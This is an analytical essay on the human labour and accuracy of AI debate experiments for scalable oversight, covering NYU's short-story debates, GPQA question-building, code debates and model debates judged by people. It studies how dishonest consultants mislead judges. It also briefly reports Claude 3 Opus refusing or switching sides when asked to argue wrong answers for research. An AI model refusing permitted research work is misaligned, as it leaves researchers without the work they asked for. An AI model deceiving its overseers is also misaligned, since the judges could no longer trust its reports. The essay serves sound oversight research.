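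Between February and August 2023, the researchers collected 413 sessions. In 163 of them, the language model GPT-4 played the experts' role, and judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted too little of the story and was bad at defending wrong answers, so these results reflect the abilities of a 2023 model. The other 250 sessions had human experts. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40% of the time.

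### A price on the judge's time

A judge who asks for enough quotes can eventually read the whole story, and then there is no expertise gap left to test. To discourage this, the researchers charged judges for each extra round. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the charge aside, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who says 50% scores −1, and one who gave the right answer only a 1% chance scores −6.6.

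With this formula, judges get the highest expected score by reporting their true confidence. If a judge is 70% sure of an answer, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88. Reporting 90% gives −1.10, because the added loss if the answer is wrong outweighs the gain if it is right.

The 0.05 penalty for each round discourages judges from spending time on rounds that would tell them little. The score is measured in bits, so continuing is worthwhile if the judge expects another round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. A judge at 50% should continue if the next round is likely to move them to at least 63% for either answer. At 90%, an improvement equivalent to reaching about 91.5% is enough. Above roughly 99.5%, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain, so no further round can be worth the penalty.

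The penalty for another round was therefore small for most judges, as the researchers had intended. Judges still stopped earlier than they should have. The researchers suggested that judges were also put off by the time and effort of another round, which the formula did not include. Judges also earned no money for their scores, only a place on a leaderboard. Bowman (2023), one of the researchers, described the incentives as "cookies and praise" in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

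The penalty applies only to the judge's decision to continue. It is the same in debate and consultancy, although another round also requires two experts to write in debate and only one in consultancy. A judge who follows the formula perfectly will therefore economise on judging but not on total labour.

### Two hours a debate

The paper does not report hours worked. One of its co-authors later estimated from memory that a human debate took around two person-hours in total, or 40 minutes each if split equally among three people. This is the only figure for the study. At that rate, the 154 debates took about 308 person-hours, equivalent to two weeks' work by all of Ought's participants in late 2019.

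It is unclear whether the estimate includes reading the story, which took about half an hour according to the co-author and 20 to 45 minutes according to Bowman. To reduce reading time, the researchers usually chose two or three participants to read each story and then held several debates about it. The paper gives an average of 2.87 debates per story, which implies about 54 stories. At half an hour per reading, two or three readers per story would have spent 54 to 81 hours in total, or 21 to 32 minutes per debate. If both debaters had read a new story for every debate, the reading would have taken 154 hours. Participants may also have used some of this reading for the consultancies, which would further reduce the reading time per debate.

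This saving is the term R/m in the identity for labour per question, but the number of questions on one story is limited. A judge who has seen quotes from a story in one debate already knows something about it in the next, so the researchers let each participant judge only one question per story. Three of the 19 participants had read the story, which left at most 16 sessions that could use it. OpenAI's labellers could compare several summaries after one reading because they were supposed to know the text.

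Each judge can give only one verdict per story, so adding questions about the same story requires more judges, and a judge who gives more verdicts needs more stories. One judge giving 100 verdicts needs 100 stories, each of which other people have to read, while ten judges giving ten verdicts each could use ten stories in total. The researchers listed this among the open problems for collecting judgements on a large scale, and added that judges become more familiar with a subject as they work, even when every question is new.

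The researchers also waited until every debate about a story was over before anyone discussed it. This complicated the scheduling, which was already difficult because participants could log in whenever they liked. The researchers asked the debaters to work at set times each week so that replies would come quickly, but some debates still dragged on. The judge of the debate about *The Cool War* overlooked a point both debaters had made and apologised in the next turn, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week". A judge who returns after a week has to reread the debate, much as the programmers in Ought's relays had to read their predecessors' notes.

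Preparing and managing the experiment probably took more hours than the debates. The study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. The researchers built a website for the debates, tested several sets of rules, and recruited and supervised the debaters. According to Bowman, the students came in for several hours a week over several months. If the 13 participants from outside the research team had each worked three hours a week for 20 weeks (invented figures), they would have worked 780 hours, more than twice the estimate for all the debates. The consultancies and the sessions with GPT-4 would account for part of the difference, and training and meetings for much of the rest. If the researchers had spent 1,000 hours on the project (also invented), that would add 2.4 hours to each of the 413 sessions.

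The study also used labour that others had already paid for to build *QuALITY*. People had read the stories without a time limit, answered the questions, and said whether each question had a single best answer. They earned a 50-cent bonus whenever both responses matched the majority's. Three or five of these untimed readers had checked each question that NYU used, and five other people had tried to answer it after seeing the story for only 45 seconds. The researchers kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and most of the timed readers had not. Even so, the debaters thought that about one question in ten could be argued either way and that a few had the wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers therefore estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

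### Whether debate saved labour

According to the paper, debates were 68% as long as consultancies. Bowman said in his talk that this was measured in words, but the paper's averages suggest it refers to rounds. The totals in the table are the average number of rounds multiplied by the average per round.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | Debate as a share of consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
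| Characters by experts, per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 131% |
| Characters by experts, in total | 3,561 | 4,016 | 89% |
| Characters of quotes, in total | 977 | 1,608 | 61% |

Two debaters filled more of the space in each round than one consultant did, so the judge had nearly as much to read in a debate as in a consultancy. Including the judge's comments would not bring the figure down to 68%, because debates would still have been about 80% as long as consultancies even if judges had written their full 750 characters in every round. These estimates are approximate because they multiply averages, but the same method reproduces the paper's figure of 61% for quoted evidence. The sessions are public in Michael, Rein and Bowman's *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (2023), so anyone can count the words.

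At ordinary reading speed, the difference of 455 characters saves the judge less than half a minute. The judge saves more by having to think of and write fewer questions. In consultancy, nobody else will point out what the expert has left out, so the judge has to keep asking. Judges said that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates.

The saving in total labour is less certain, because debate needs a second expert. The next table shows total labour under two assumptions about experts' time. The first is that they spend 20 minutes per 1,000 characters they write, and the second is that they spend 13 minutes per turn. In both cases, the judge spends 10 minutes per round, and each expert's reading adds 10 minutes, because a story takes half an hour to read and is used for three questions. All the rates are invented, and were chosen so that a debate comes to about two hours.

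| Minutes of labour | Debate, by length | Consultancy, by length | Debate, by turns | Consultancy, by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' writing | 71 | 80 | 70 | 52 |
| Experts' reading | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Judging | 27 | 40 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 118 | 130 | 117 | 102 |

If experts' time depends on length, debate takes 9% less labour than consultancy, but if it depends on the number of turns, debate takes 15% more. The second assumption may be more accurate when debaters have to log in, reread the exchange and search the story for each turn. Under either assumption, judging takes about a third less time in debate, and this is the labour that scalable oversight is mainly meant to save. However, the study does not show that debate with human experts needs fewer hours overall.

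### What better judges could add

The judges differed greatly in skill. Two of the paper's authors judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, while the other judges were right in about 80% of theirs. Some of this was luck, since even a perfect judge would be expected to miss two or three of the 36 because of faulty questions. But a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would get 36 right in a row only about once in 450 attempts. One of the two authors guessed that more careful judging would raise the overall accuracy to at least 90%.

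The researchers classified the causes of the wrong verdicts, and a verdict could have several causes. Their percentages suggest that there were 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. In debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts, and the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46%. In consultancies, the most common cause, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Training should help with the first two problems more than with the third, because a better-trained consultant would also be better at hiding the evidence.

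Judges also stopped too soon. In six of the debates they got wrong (25%), they decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another two (8%), the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers proposed requiring one more round in both cases. If this corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would rise from 84% to 90%. The rule would add at most one round to each of the 154 debates, or about 19 rounds for every mistake avoided. The real number would be lower because the rule would apply to only some debates.

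The researchers held regular feedback meetings at which participants reviewed sessions that had gone wrong. By then the participants were experienced at debate, so they mostly discussed consultancy and how to question GPT-4. Judges learned to ask for the text surrounding a quote, to test how the consultant responded to the opposing interpretation, and to hide their frustration. The researchers did not record how long these meetings took. As an invented example, ten people meeting for an hour a week over 20 weeks would spend 200 hours, adding almost half an hour to each of the 413 sessions. Participants also filled in a feedback form after every session, which a routine system might not need.

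Even with this practice, judges were too confident. When they were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Bowman said judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

This overconfidence lowered judges' scores. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, while a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. The researchers attributed the poor result for consultancy to the penalty for extra rounds, but four rounds subtract at most 0.2, so without them the average would still be slightly below −1. Confident mistakes account for the rest of the shortfall. In debates, a judge who reported 84% for the chosen answer every time, and was right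 84% of the time, would have scored −0.63 before the penalty, but the actual average was around −0.8. Overconfidence therefore lowered judges' scores by about as much as two or three extra rounds would.

In the talk, Bowman called the study a "fairly intensive many-month effort". The slides suggest that few easy improvements in accuracy remained, so further training on these stories might not have achieved much more. In answer to a question, Bowman said that a successful debate would often be close to a proof, which makes the method "very expensive to run in a reliable way". He expected that it might need only a very small group of heavily trained judges, because he saw it as a way to verify safety or check other methods, not as a product for the public.

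### Ten percentage points

Soon after publication, one reader objected online that the effect was small and the paper's tone too positive. The reader pointed out that only one difference in accuracy among the four conditions was significant, with a p-value of 0.04 and no sign of a correction for multiple comparisons.

The result is fragile. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487. The sessions were not a random sample. The researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, after participants had been debating for months, which may have put consultancy at a disadvantage.

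A co-author replied that the main comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, and that the researchers had expected a clear difference there from the start. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The co-author also considered consultancy a strong baseline, because a persistent judge could question the consultant for as long as necessary. They thought the result was best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and effort.

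The other part of the reply was that such data are hard to collect, because debates take a long time and somebody has to train, supervise and motivate the participants. The researchers had roughly an even chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and would have needed about 256 sessions in each condition to raise that chance to 80%. That would have required 102 more debates, taking about 204 hours, and 160 more consultancies, along with more stories and more people to read them.

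A larger expertise gap might produce a larger effect, which would need fewer sessions to detect. But the researchers had to create a new gap every time a judge took on a question, and they could manage only about half an hour of reading. Members of the group turned to GPQA, a set of harder questions on which specialists already have an advantage over other people. Later trials on reading comprehension, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used language models as debaters, which removed the human labour of reading the stories and writing the arguments.

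## New York University's search for harder questions, 2023–2024

Any judge in NYU's short-story debates could have learned what the debaters knew by reading the story for half an hour. The stories were also available online, so judges had to work without the internet. Bowman said in 2023 that the group wanted to test debate on careful judges who had every normal resource, perhaps for many hours, and still had to rely on the debaters. The group commissioned science questions that only specialists could answer, and it put programming questions to people who could not program. Most of the labour went into writing questions, checking them and testing designs, which the time per debate does not include.

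### Questions that a web search does not answer

In late 2023, David Rein and colleagues at NYU published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics written by people with PhD-level training in the subject. An expert in the same field tried to answer each question, the writer had one chance to revise it, and a second expert then tried it. Three people with expertise in other sciences also tried each question, with free use of the web.

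One chemistry question describes a reaction with a bright yellow product and asks how many distinct isomers the final product contains. Bowman guessed that many papers about these compounds would not mention the colour. Chemists learn such details through practice, and an outsider may not find them by searching.

Experts in the right field answered 65% of the complete set correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks models' scores, gives 34% for the non-experts, compared with 25% for guessing. The page attributes both the 65% and the 34% to the 198 most strictly chosen questions, but the 65% comes from the complete set, and the 34% presumably does too. The non-experts spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, about the time it takes to read one of the short stories, and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

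The figure of 65% is too low, because some validators recognised their own mistakes. The researchers found from the validators' comments that this happened in a quarter of the disagreements. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. The other 26% includes faulty questions, but also good questions that a validator got wrong without realising it, since two experts in the same subfield may know different things.

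### What an accepted question costs

The contractors earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary. One of its authors later roughly estimated that each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert checks. That makes two hours per question, half of it from people in the question's field. At this rate, 546 questions would cost nearly $109,000, which is roughly consistent with the total.

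Many of these questions failed the checks. The strictest selection, called the diamond set, contains questions that the non-experts got wrong and both experts answered correctly, or that one expert answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the sizes of the three nested sets. The last two columns show the labour and cost of all 546 questions divided by the number kept.

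| Set | Questions kept | Share discarded | Hours per question kept | Cost per question kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | none | 2.0 | $220 |
| Main | 448 | 18% | 2.4 | $268 |
| Diamond | 198 | 64% | 5.5 | $606 |

The hours are probably a little low. If the non-experts took 35 minutes per check and the other stages took as long as the breakdown suggests, the work took 2.75 hours for a question and 7.6 hours for a diamond question.

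A diamond question takes 5.5 hours of labour to produce, more than the roughly two hours needed to hold a debate about a short story. But the question can be reused. If ten judges each decide one debate about it, the labour of producing it comes to 33 minutes per debate. Human debaters would have to be paid for every debate. At $100 an hour, two specialists who each spent 40 minutes on a debate would cost $133, not including the judge's pay.

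Higher pay might not attract enough specialists either. Those with the deepest knowledge mostly have good jobs and are not looking for extra income, so the NYU group had to rely partly on specialists' interest in helping to evaluate AI.

### What the checking buys

More than half of the labour in GPQA went into checking questions, but some errors remained. In one physics question, the second expert noticed that the wording confused a quantum state with a quantum channel, the process that acts on the state. The question had already been through its only round of revision, so the mistake stayed in.

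Question sets with less checking have had more errors. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large test written by experts, did not have to verify a question's reasoning in full if this would take more than five minutes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 86 rejected answers among 202 of that test's physics questions to errors in the test. It also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory.

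GPQA's diamond set appears to be much cleaner, though no one has audited it in the same way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared the answers of weaker and stronger models to find suspicious answer keys, and flagged 6 of 165 diamond questions. A flag may mean only that the wrong answer is very tempting. The auditors could not check the flags with non-experts, who cannot reliably judge such questions, so they treated all of GPQA's keys as correct.

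Even checking questions that someone else has written takes a lot of expert time. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical questions and assess a model's answer. The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers marked 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the answer in the key. If the median is close to the average, the work took about 308 hours of clinicians' time, or 1.4 hours for each of the 222 remaining questions. The rejection rate was probably higher than usual, because the researchers had mostly picked questions on which a model disagreed with the key.

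Faulty questions also waste the labour of the debates held on them. Suppose 26% of the questions in a debate study have no correct answer among the two choices, so that judges score 50% on them whatever the method. On the sound questions, judges are right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, as in the NYU study. The measured difference then shrinks from 10 points to 7.4, and an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 580 sessions in each condition instead of 256. At two hours a session, the extra sessions across both conditions would take around 1,300 hours. Checking all 546 GPQA questions took about 820 hours by the rough breakdown, so careful checking can save more labour than it takes.

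### Wrong answers worth defending

GPQA came with explanations of the right answers, but a debate also needs a good argument for a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 experts, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, to prepare GPQA's diamond set for this kind of research. A language model drafted a deceptive solution to each question, and the experts tried to make the error in each subtle enough to fool a non-expert. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. They also changed the answer choices in 19 questions, most often because they could not write an adequate deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong answers. Seven questions proved unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the original writers.

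Recchia and colleagues did not report how long the experts' work took. If the experts had spent half an hour on each draft they changed (an invented figure), they would have added 82 hours to the roughly 1,100 that NYU's contractors had already spent on the questions.

When GPQA came out, models were too weak to debate its questions. Bowman said that GPT-4 with a search tool got 39% of them right, hardly better than the non-experts. Google DeepMind later tried debates on GPQA with a weaker model as the judge and, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, did not get a positive result. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the diamond set, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on that set because they all scored so highly (*GPQA Diamond*).

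A set of questions can therefore stop being a useful test of models within three years. Recchia and colleagues argue that such a set can still show whether a method of oversight helps a weak judge, and models that know the answers make better experts than those of 2023 did. But a judge with unrestricted web access can now ask one of these models directly, so an experimenter would have to restrict access again, as with the short stories.

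Researchers have since tested lay judges without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on specialist science topics. They found that reading a debate between models raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

### Judges who could not program

In 2024, some of the NYU researchers tried instead to widen the gap by choosing judges who knew less. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the experiment. The judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. GPT-4 had made up the wrong output. Two models debated the question, or a single model acted as consultant, and the judge could also search the web.

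The five judges knew nothing about programming, but they had worked on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which gave its judges five weeks of practice, so they needed little new instruction. Reusing them saved a lot of training time for such a small experiment. If each judge had needed ten hours of training (an invented figure), the 50 hours would have added an average of 75 minutes to each of the 40 sessions.

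Their experience may not have prepared them for every part of the job, however. In the earlier study, debaters could support their claims with verified quotes from a story. In the code debates, judges had to find independent evidence themselves, and they seldom searched for any. Several of their searches were a single variable name, which means nothing outside its program. One reader of the postmortem wondered why no judge had asked both models what to search for.

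In each pilot, every judge decided two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions. The first pilot used easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo, while the second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus.

| | First pilot, debate | First pilot, consultancy | Second pilot, debate | Second pilot, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, of 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Turns per session | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
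| Searches per session | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Judges did slightly better in consultancy, but ten sessions per condition are far too few to compare the two methods. The researchers were more concerned by how well consultancy worked. They wanted to imitate an AI system that understands much more than its judge and can exploit the difference, so a dishonest consultant should have fooled the judge fairly often.

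The average confidence figures in the postmortem imply that the consultant defended the wrong answer in seven consultancies, five in the first pilot and two in the second, and that the judge found the right answer in all of them. Human consultants defending the wrong answer in the short-story study had won 40% of their sessions. At that rate, if the sessions were independent, consultants would lose all seven about 3% of the time.

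### Models that argued badly for wrong answers

One of the easy programs counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", so it returned 0 for "Hello world". The consultant had to defend the answer 1. When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant replied that the program worked in an abstract, metaphorical way. In a debate about another program, a model admitted that its answer was implausible. The gap was also smaller than the researchers had intended, because at least one judge worked through a program step by step and solved it without relying on the models.

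Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions contained any hint of misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those hints. On easy programs, which it could solve, it still often refused or argued for the other side. On hard programs it defended wrong answers more readily, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. Giving each model a step-by-step record of the program running, altered where necessary to fit the wrong answer, helped only a little.

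Recchia and colleagues found similar faults in explanations that an earlier version of GPT-4 had written for 648 programming problems. Human programmers found problems in half of the explanations that reached the right conclusion about a program.

The researchers dropped the project after the second pilot. They did not count the experiment as evidence against debate, because without a persuasive dishonest model it had not tested what they wanted to test. They had not tried training a model to argue for wrong answers or using one without the usual training against deception. They had considered an automated judge, which would have let them test changes without paying people, but it would have had to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

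### Charging for designs that fail

The postmortem gives no hours, pay or total cost. The judging itself was probably a small part of the work. If each of the 40 sessions took half an hour, the judges spent 20 hours, and no human debaters had to be paid. If the eight people involved in the research had spent 25 hours each on prompts, software and analysis, that would be another 200 hours. (Both figures are invented.)

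These hours belong in T in the identity for labour per question. But an abandoned pilot produces no usable verdicts to divide them among, so they disappear from the record unless a later study includes them. The labour of building a set of questions disappears in the same way when a different team uses the set.

If a later study held 400 debates on GPQA's diamond questions, at two hours each, the debates would take 800 hours. Producing the questions took about 1,090 hours, and the abandoned pilot took 220 on the invented figures. Including both, labour would come to 5.3 hours per debate. With 4,000 debates on the same questions, it would fall to 2.3 hours, but each question would be used in about 20 debates, each needing a judge who had not seen that question before.

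## Human judges of debates between models, 2024–2026

When language models read the stories and write the arguments, the reading term (R/m) and the writing term (D·w) in the identity for labour per question fall to zero. The remaining human labour is the judges' time (s·k·j) and the hours spent finding, training and managing judges (T/N).

In 2023, NYU's judges gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4 because the model argued too badly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and collected thousands of human judgements between November 2023 and January 2024.

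### Over a thousand hours of judging

The questions again came from *QuALITY*, and the judges could not see the stories. Two copies of the model defended opposite answers for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software checked their quotes against the story. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. One debate therefore took 96 drafts, more than anyone would pay people to write. Consultants could write up to 300 words per round, so debate and consultancy transcripts each had at most 900 words of argument, or about four minutes' reading.

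The researchers tested an interactive and a static version of each method. Judges in the interactive version could comment or ask questions between rounds, while judges in the static version read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions.

The paper reports "over a thousand hours" of judging and 6,476 judgements, but it is unclear which judgements the hours cover. The table shows how long each judgement would have taken if the total was exactly 1,000 hours, so the times are minimums.

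| Judgements included | Number | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,476 | 9.3 |
| The ten experiments the paper lists | 4,314 | 13.9 |
| Pilots and main test only | 3,315 | 18.1 |
| Main test only | 953 | 63.0 |

An hour is implausibly long for reading 900 words and choosing an answer, so the total almost certainly covers more than the main test. The task more likely took 9 to 18 minutes. Reading takes less than half of that, and the judges also had to weigh the quotes and explain their decisions.

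The paper describes the thousand hours as time spent giving judgements, which suggests that the total leaves out instruction and meetings. It may still include practice. The ten listed experiments don't account for 2,162 of the judgements, which probably come from training and testing the judges. If these took as long on average as the others, they took up a third of the judging time.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

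The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They selected people based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, and deliberately did not use the correct answers. Developers could use the same procedure in production, where there would be no answer key, but it doesn't remove mistakes that judges share.

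The 21 judges then spent five weeks on seven pilots, in which the researchers changed the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments. The pilots produced 2,362 judgements, about two and a half times as many as the main test. In the main test, each judge received 47 questions over four weeks. At 9 to 18 minutes per question, that is about two to three and a half hours a week. The researchers collected 953 of the 987 possible judgements. They gave judges no feedback during the main test, so that learning would not affect the results.

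They also nearly ran out of questions. As at NYU, a judge could see only one question about any story, and only about 200 questions met this and the other criteria. The pilots used 144 of these and the main test used 47. At NYU, people's reading time had limited the number of stories. Here models did the reading, so the limit was the supply of suitable stories with well-checked questions.

### What the judges got right

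Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Without a transcript, they were right 60% of the time, though this baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy was stronger in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048).

The main test had 953 judgements, about 238 in each of its four conditions, which is close to the 256 that the NYU group would have needed to detect a ten-point difference reliably. With human experts, 953 two-hour sessions would have taken about 1,900 hours. But the judgements cover only 47 questions. If the right answer to one question is easy to defend, most of its judges will be right, so 953 judgements provide less information than they would if each were about a different question.

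Questioning the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. The NYU group had added questions because it thought judges needed them. If judges don't need to ask questions, they can read a finished debate at any time, without waiting for replies or coming back to a half-forgotten argument. The result may not hold for other subjects, since all the evidence was in a single story and the models could search it for quotes without the judge's help.

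Longer arguments may not be worth the judge's time either. One pilot compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Over three rounds, that raises the judge's reading from roughly 570 words to 1,950. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the pilots and the main test, so tripling the reading could have raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, though, nine found longer arguments easier to judge and seven wanted more than three rounds. Thirteen said they relied mostly on the quotes.

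The researchers read the transcript of every wrong verdict and recorded what had contributed to it, sometimes listing several causes. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. The judge had been inattentive in 25% and had selected the wrong answer by accident in 4%. Perfectly attentive judges would therefore have raised accuracy from 88% to at most 91% or 92%. In consultancies, the main problem, as at NYU, was that a dishonest consultant withheld the key evidence, which contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts.

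Accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. Most of the variation came from consultancies in which the model defended the wrong answer, but chance would produce some of this pattern. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, including roughly 23 on debates and 11 on consultancies for the wrong answer. If every judge had an 88% chance of being right in a debate, their scores over 23 debates would still have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If every judge had a 65% chance (an invented figure) of being right in a consultancy for the wrong answer, the standard deviation over 11 of them would be 14 points. With so few verdicts per judge, it is hard to separate differences in skill from luck.

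### Paying for more votes

Several judges had answered each question, so the researchers could test how much pooling their judgements would help. Pooling up to six judgements raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and the best methods gave more weight to confident judges. If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right 98.6% of the time, so the judges here seem to have shared relatively few errors. However, there were 47 questions, so each one changes the measured accuracy by about two percentage points.

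Six judgements take 56 to 109 minutes at the rates above, slightly less than one NYU debate between people. The researchers could not tell whether voting corrected for judges' lapses or for models' weak arguments. If weak arguments are the problem, each judge should see a new debate on the same question. Having models produce these extra debates adds no human labour, whereas using human debaters would add a lot.

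Discarding uncertain verdicts takes less labour. When the researchers excluded static-debate judgements made with less than 75% confidence, accuracy on the rest was 94%. They kept 65% of the judgements, so each accepted verdict took about one and a half times the labour, and the questions whose verdicts were discarded still had no answer. This method works only if judges know when they are unsure. The judges in this study were slightly underconfident in debate, whereas NYU's had been overconfident.

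### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories in *QuALITY* were mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The researchers chose them partly because judges would have no relevant real-world knowledge. Mistaken intuition contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead looked for judges with strong opinions. They compared people with mainstream views about COVID-19 with people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

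To find these judges, the researchers surveyed 650 people through the recruitment website Prolific, shortlisted 158 and kept 68, half from each group. The survey took a median of 9.5 minutes and paid about $16 an hour. Including Prolific's fees, it cost $1,973, or $29 for each judge they kept.

The judges assessed 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. They first gave a verdict and their confidence in it. They then read three rounds of argument from one or two copies of GPT-4o, responding after each round, and judged the claim again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges could not see the sources themselves.

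Rahman and colleagues kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies after removing incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions. Judging took an average of 11 minutes per session, or about 164 hours in total. The survey used to find suitable judges took about another 103 hours, or nearly 7 minutes per session. If judging had been paid at the survey's rate, each verdict would have cost about $2.90, plus $2.20 for the survey.

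The next table shows how accurate the judges were before and after the arguments.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Carro and colleagues found a larger gain of 16 points for specialist science topics, but their judges started at 41% accuracy and had more room to improve.

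The paper emphasises that, after the arguments, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, against 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The gap between the groups comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate, so the figures do not show that debate itself helped mainstream judges three times as much. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13).

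In consultancies where the consultant defended the right answer, mainstream judges ended up right 86% of the time and sceptical judges 82%. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, mainstream judges accepted it 71% of the time and sceptical judges 53%. Sceptical judges may simply have been warier of a confident adviser. These rates are based on counts worked out from the paper's percentages.

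The order of the experiment probably favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice as well. They probably did not know much more about COVID-19, since they were only slightly more accurate before reading any arguments, but they may have been better at weighing what they read.

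The figures above are for COVID-19 claims, where debate beat consultancy by 10 points overall. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so the effect on climate claims was presumably smaller.

### Carelessness and conviction

Two judges can disagree because one misread a quote or because they trust different sources. Attention checks, more time and extra votes help with careless errors, since a judge who makes one might get the same question right on another day. A judge who distrusts medical journals may read every word, write a thoughtful explanation and still reject the evidence. Filtering out quick or incomplete sessions won't remove that judge, and another judge with the same beliefs would probably decide the same way.

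The result of a vote therefore depends on who is on the panel. Suppose mainstream judges each have an 80% chance of being right about a claim and sceptical judges a 30% chance (both figures are invented). A majority of seven mainstream judges would be right 97% of the time, and a majority of seven sceptical judges only 13%. A panel of four mainstream and three sceptical judges would reach the right majority 71% of the time. If judges erred only through carelessness, and each had an 80% chance of being right, it would not matter which seven were chosen. On a different claim the sceptical judges might be more accurate, and without an answer key nobody running the panel would know which group was right more often.

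In the COVID-19 study, beliefs made much less difference to accuracy than in this example. Before reading any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptical judges about 61%. Many of the claims were too specific for a general opinion to settle. For example, somebody who thinks masks work still has to decide how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The two groups may still have given different answers, since they could have been wrong about different claims.

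How strongly a judge holds an opinion may matter more than which side it favours. In the debates, among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Confident judges may have been harder to persuade, or the false answer may have been easier to defend on the claims they were confident about.

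Overconfidence also makes it harder to weight votes by confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, leaving the judges' stated confidence less informative than a constant 50%.

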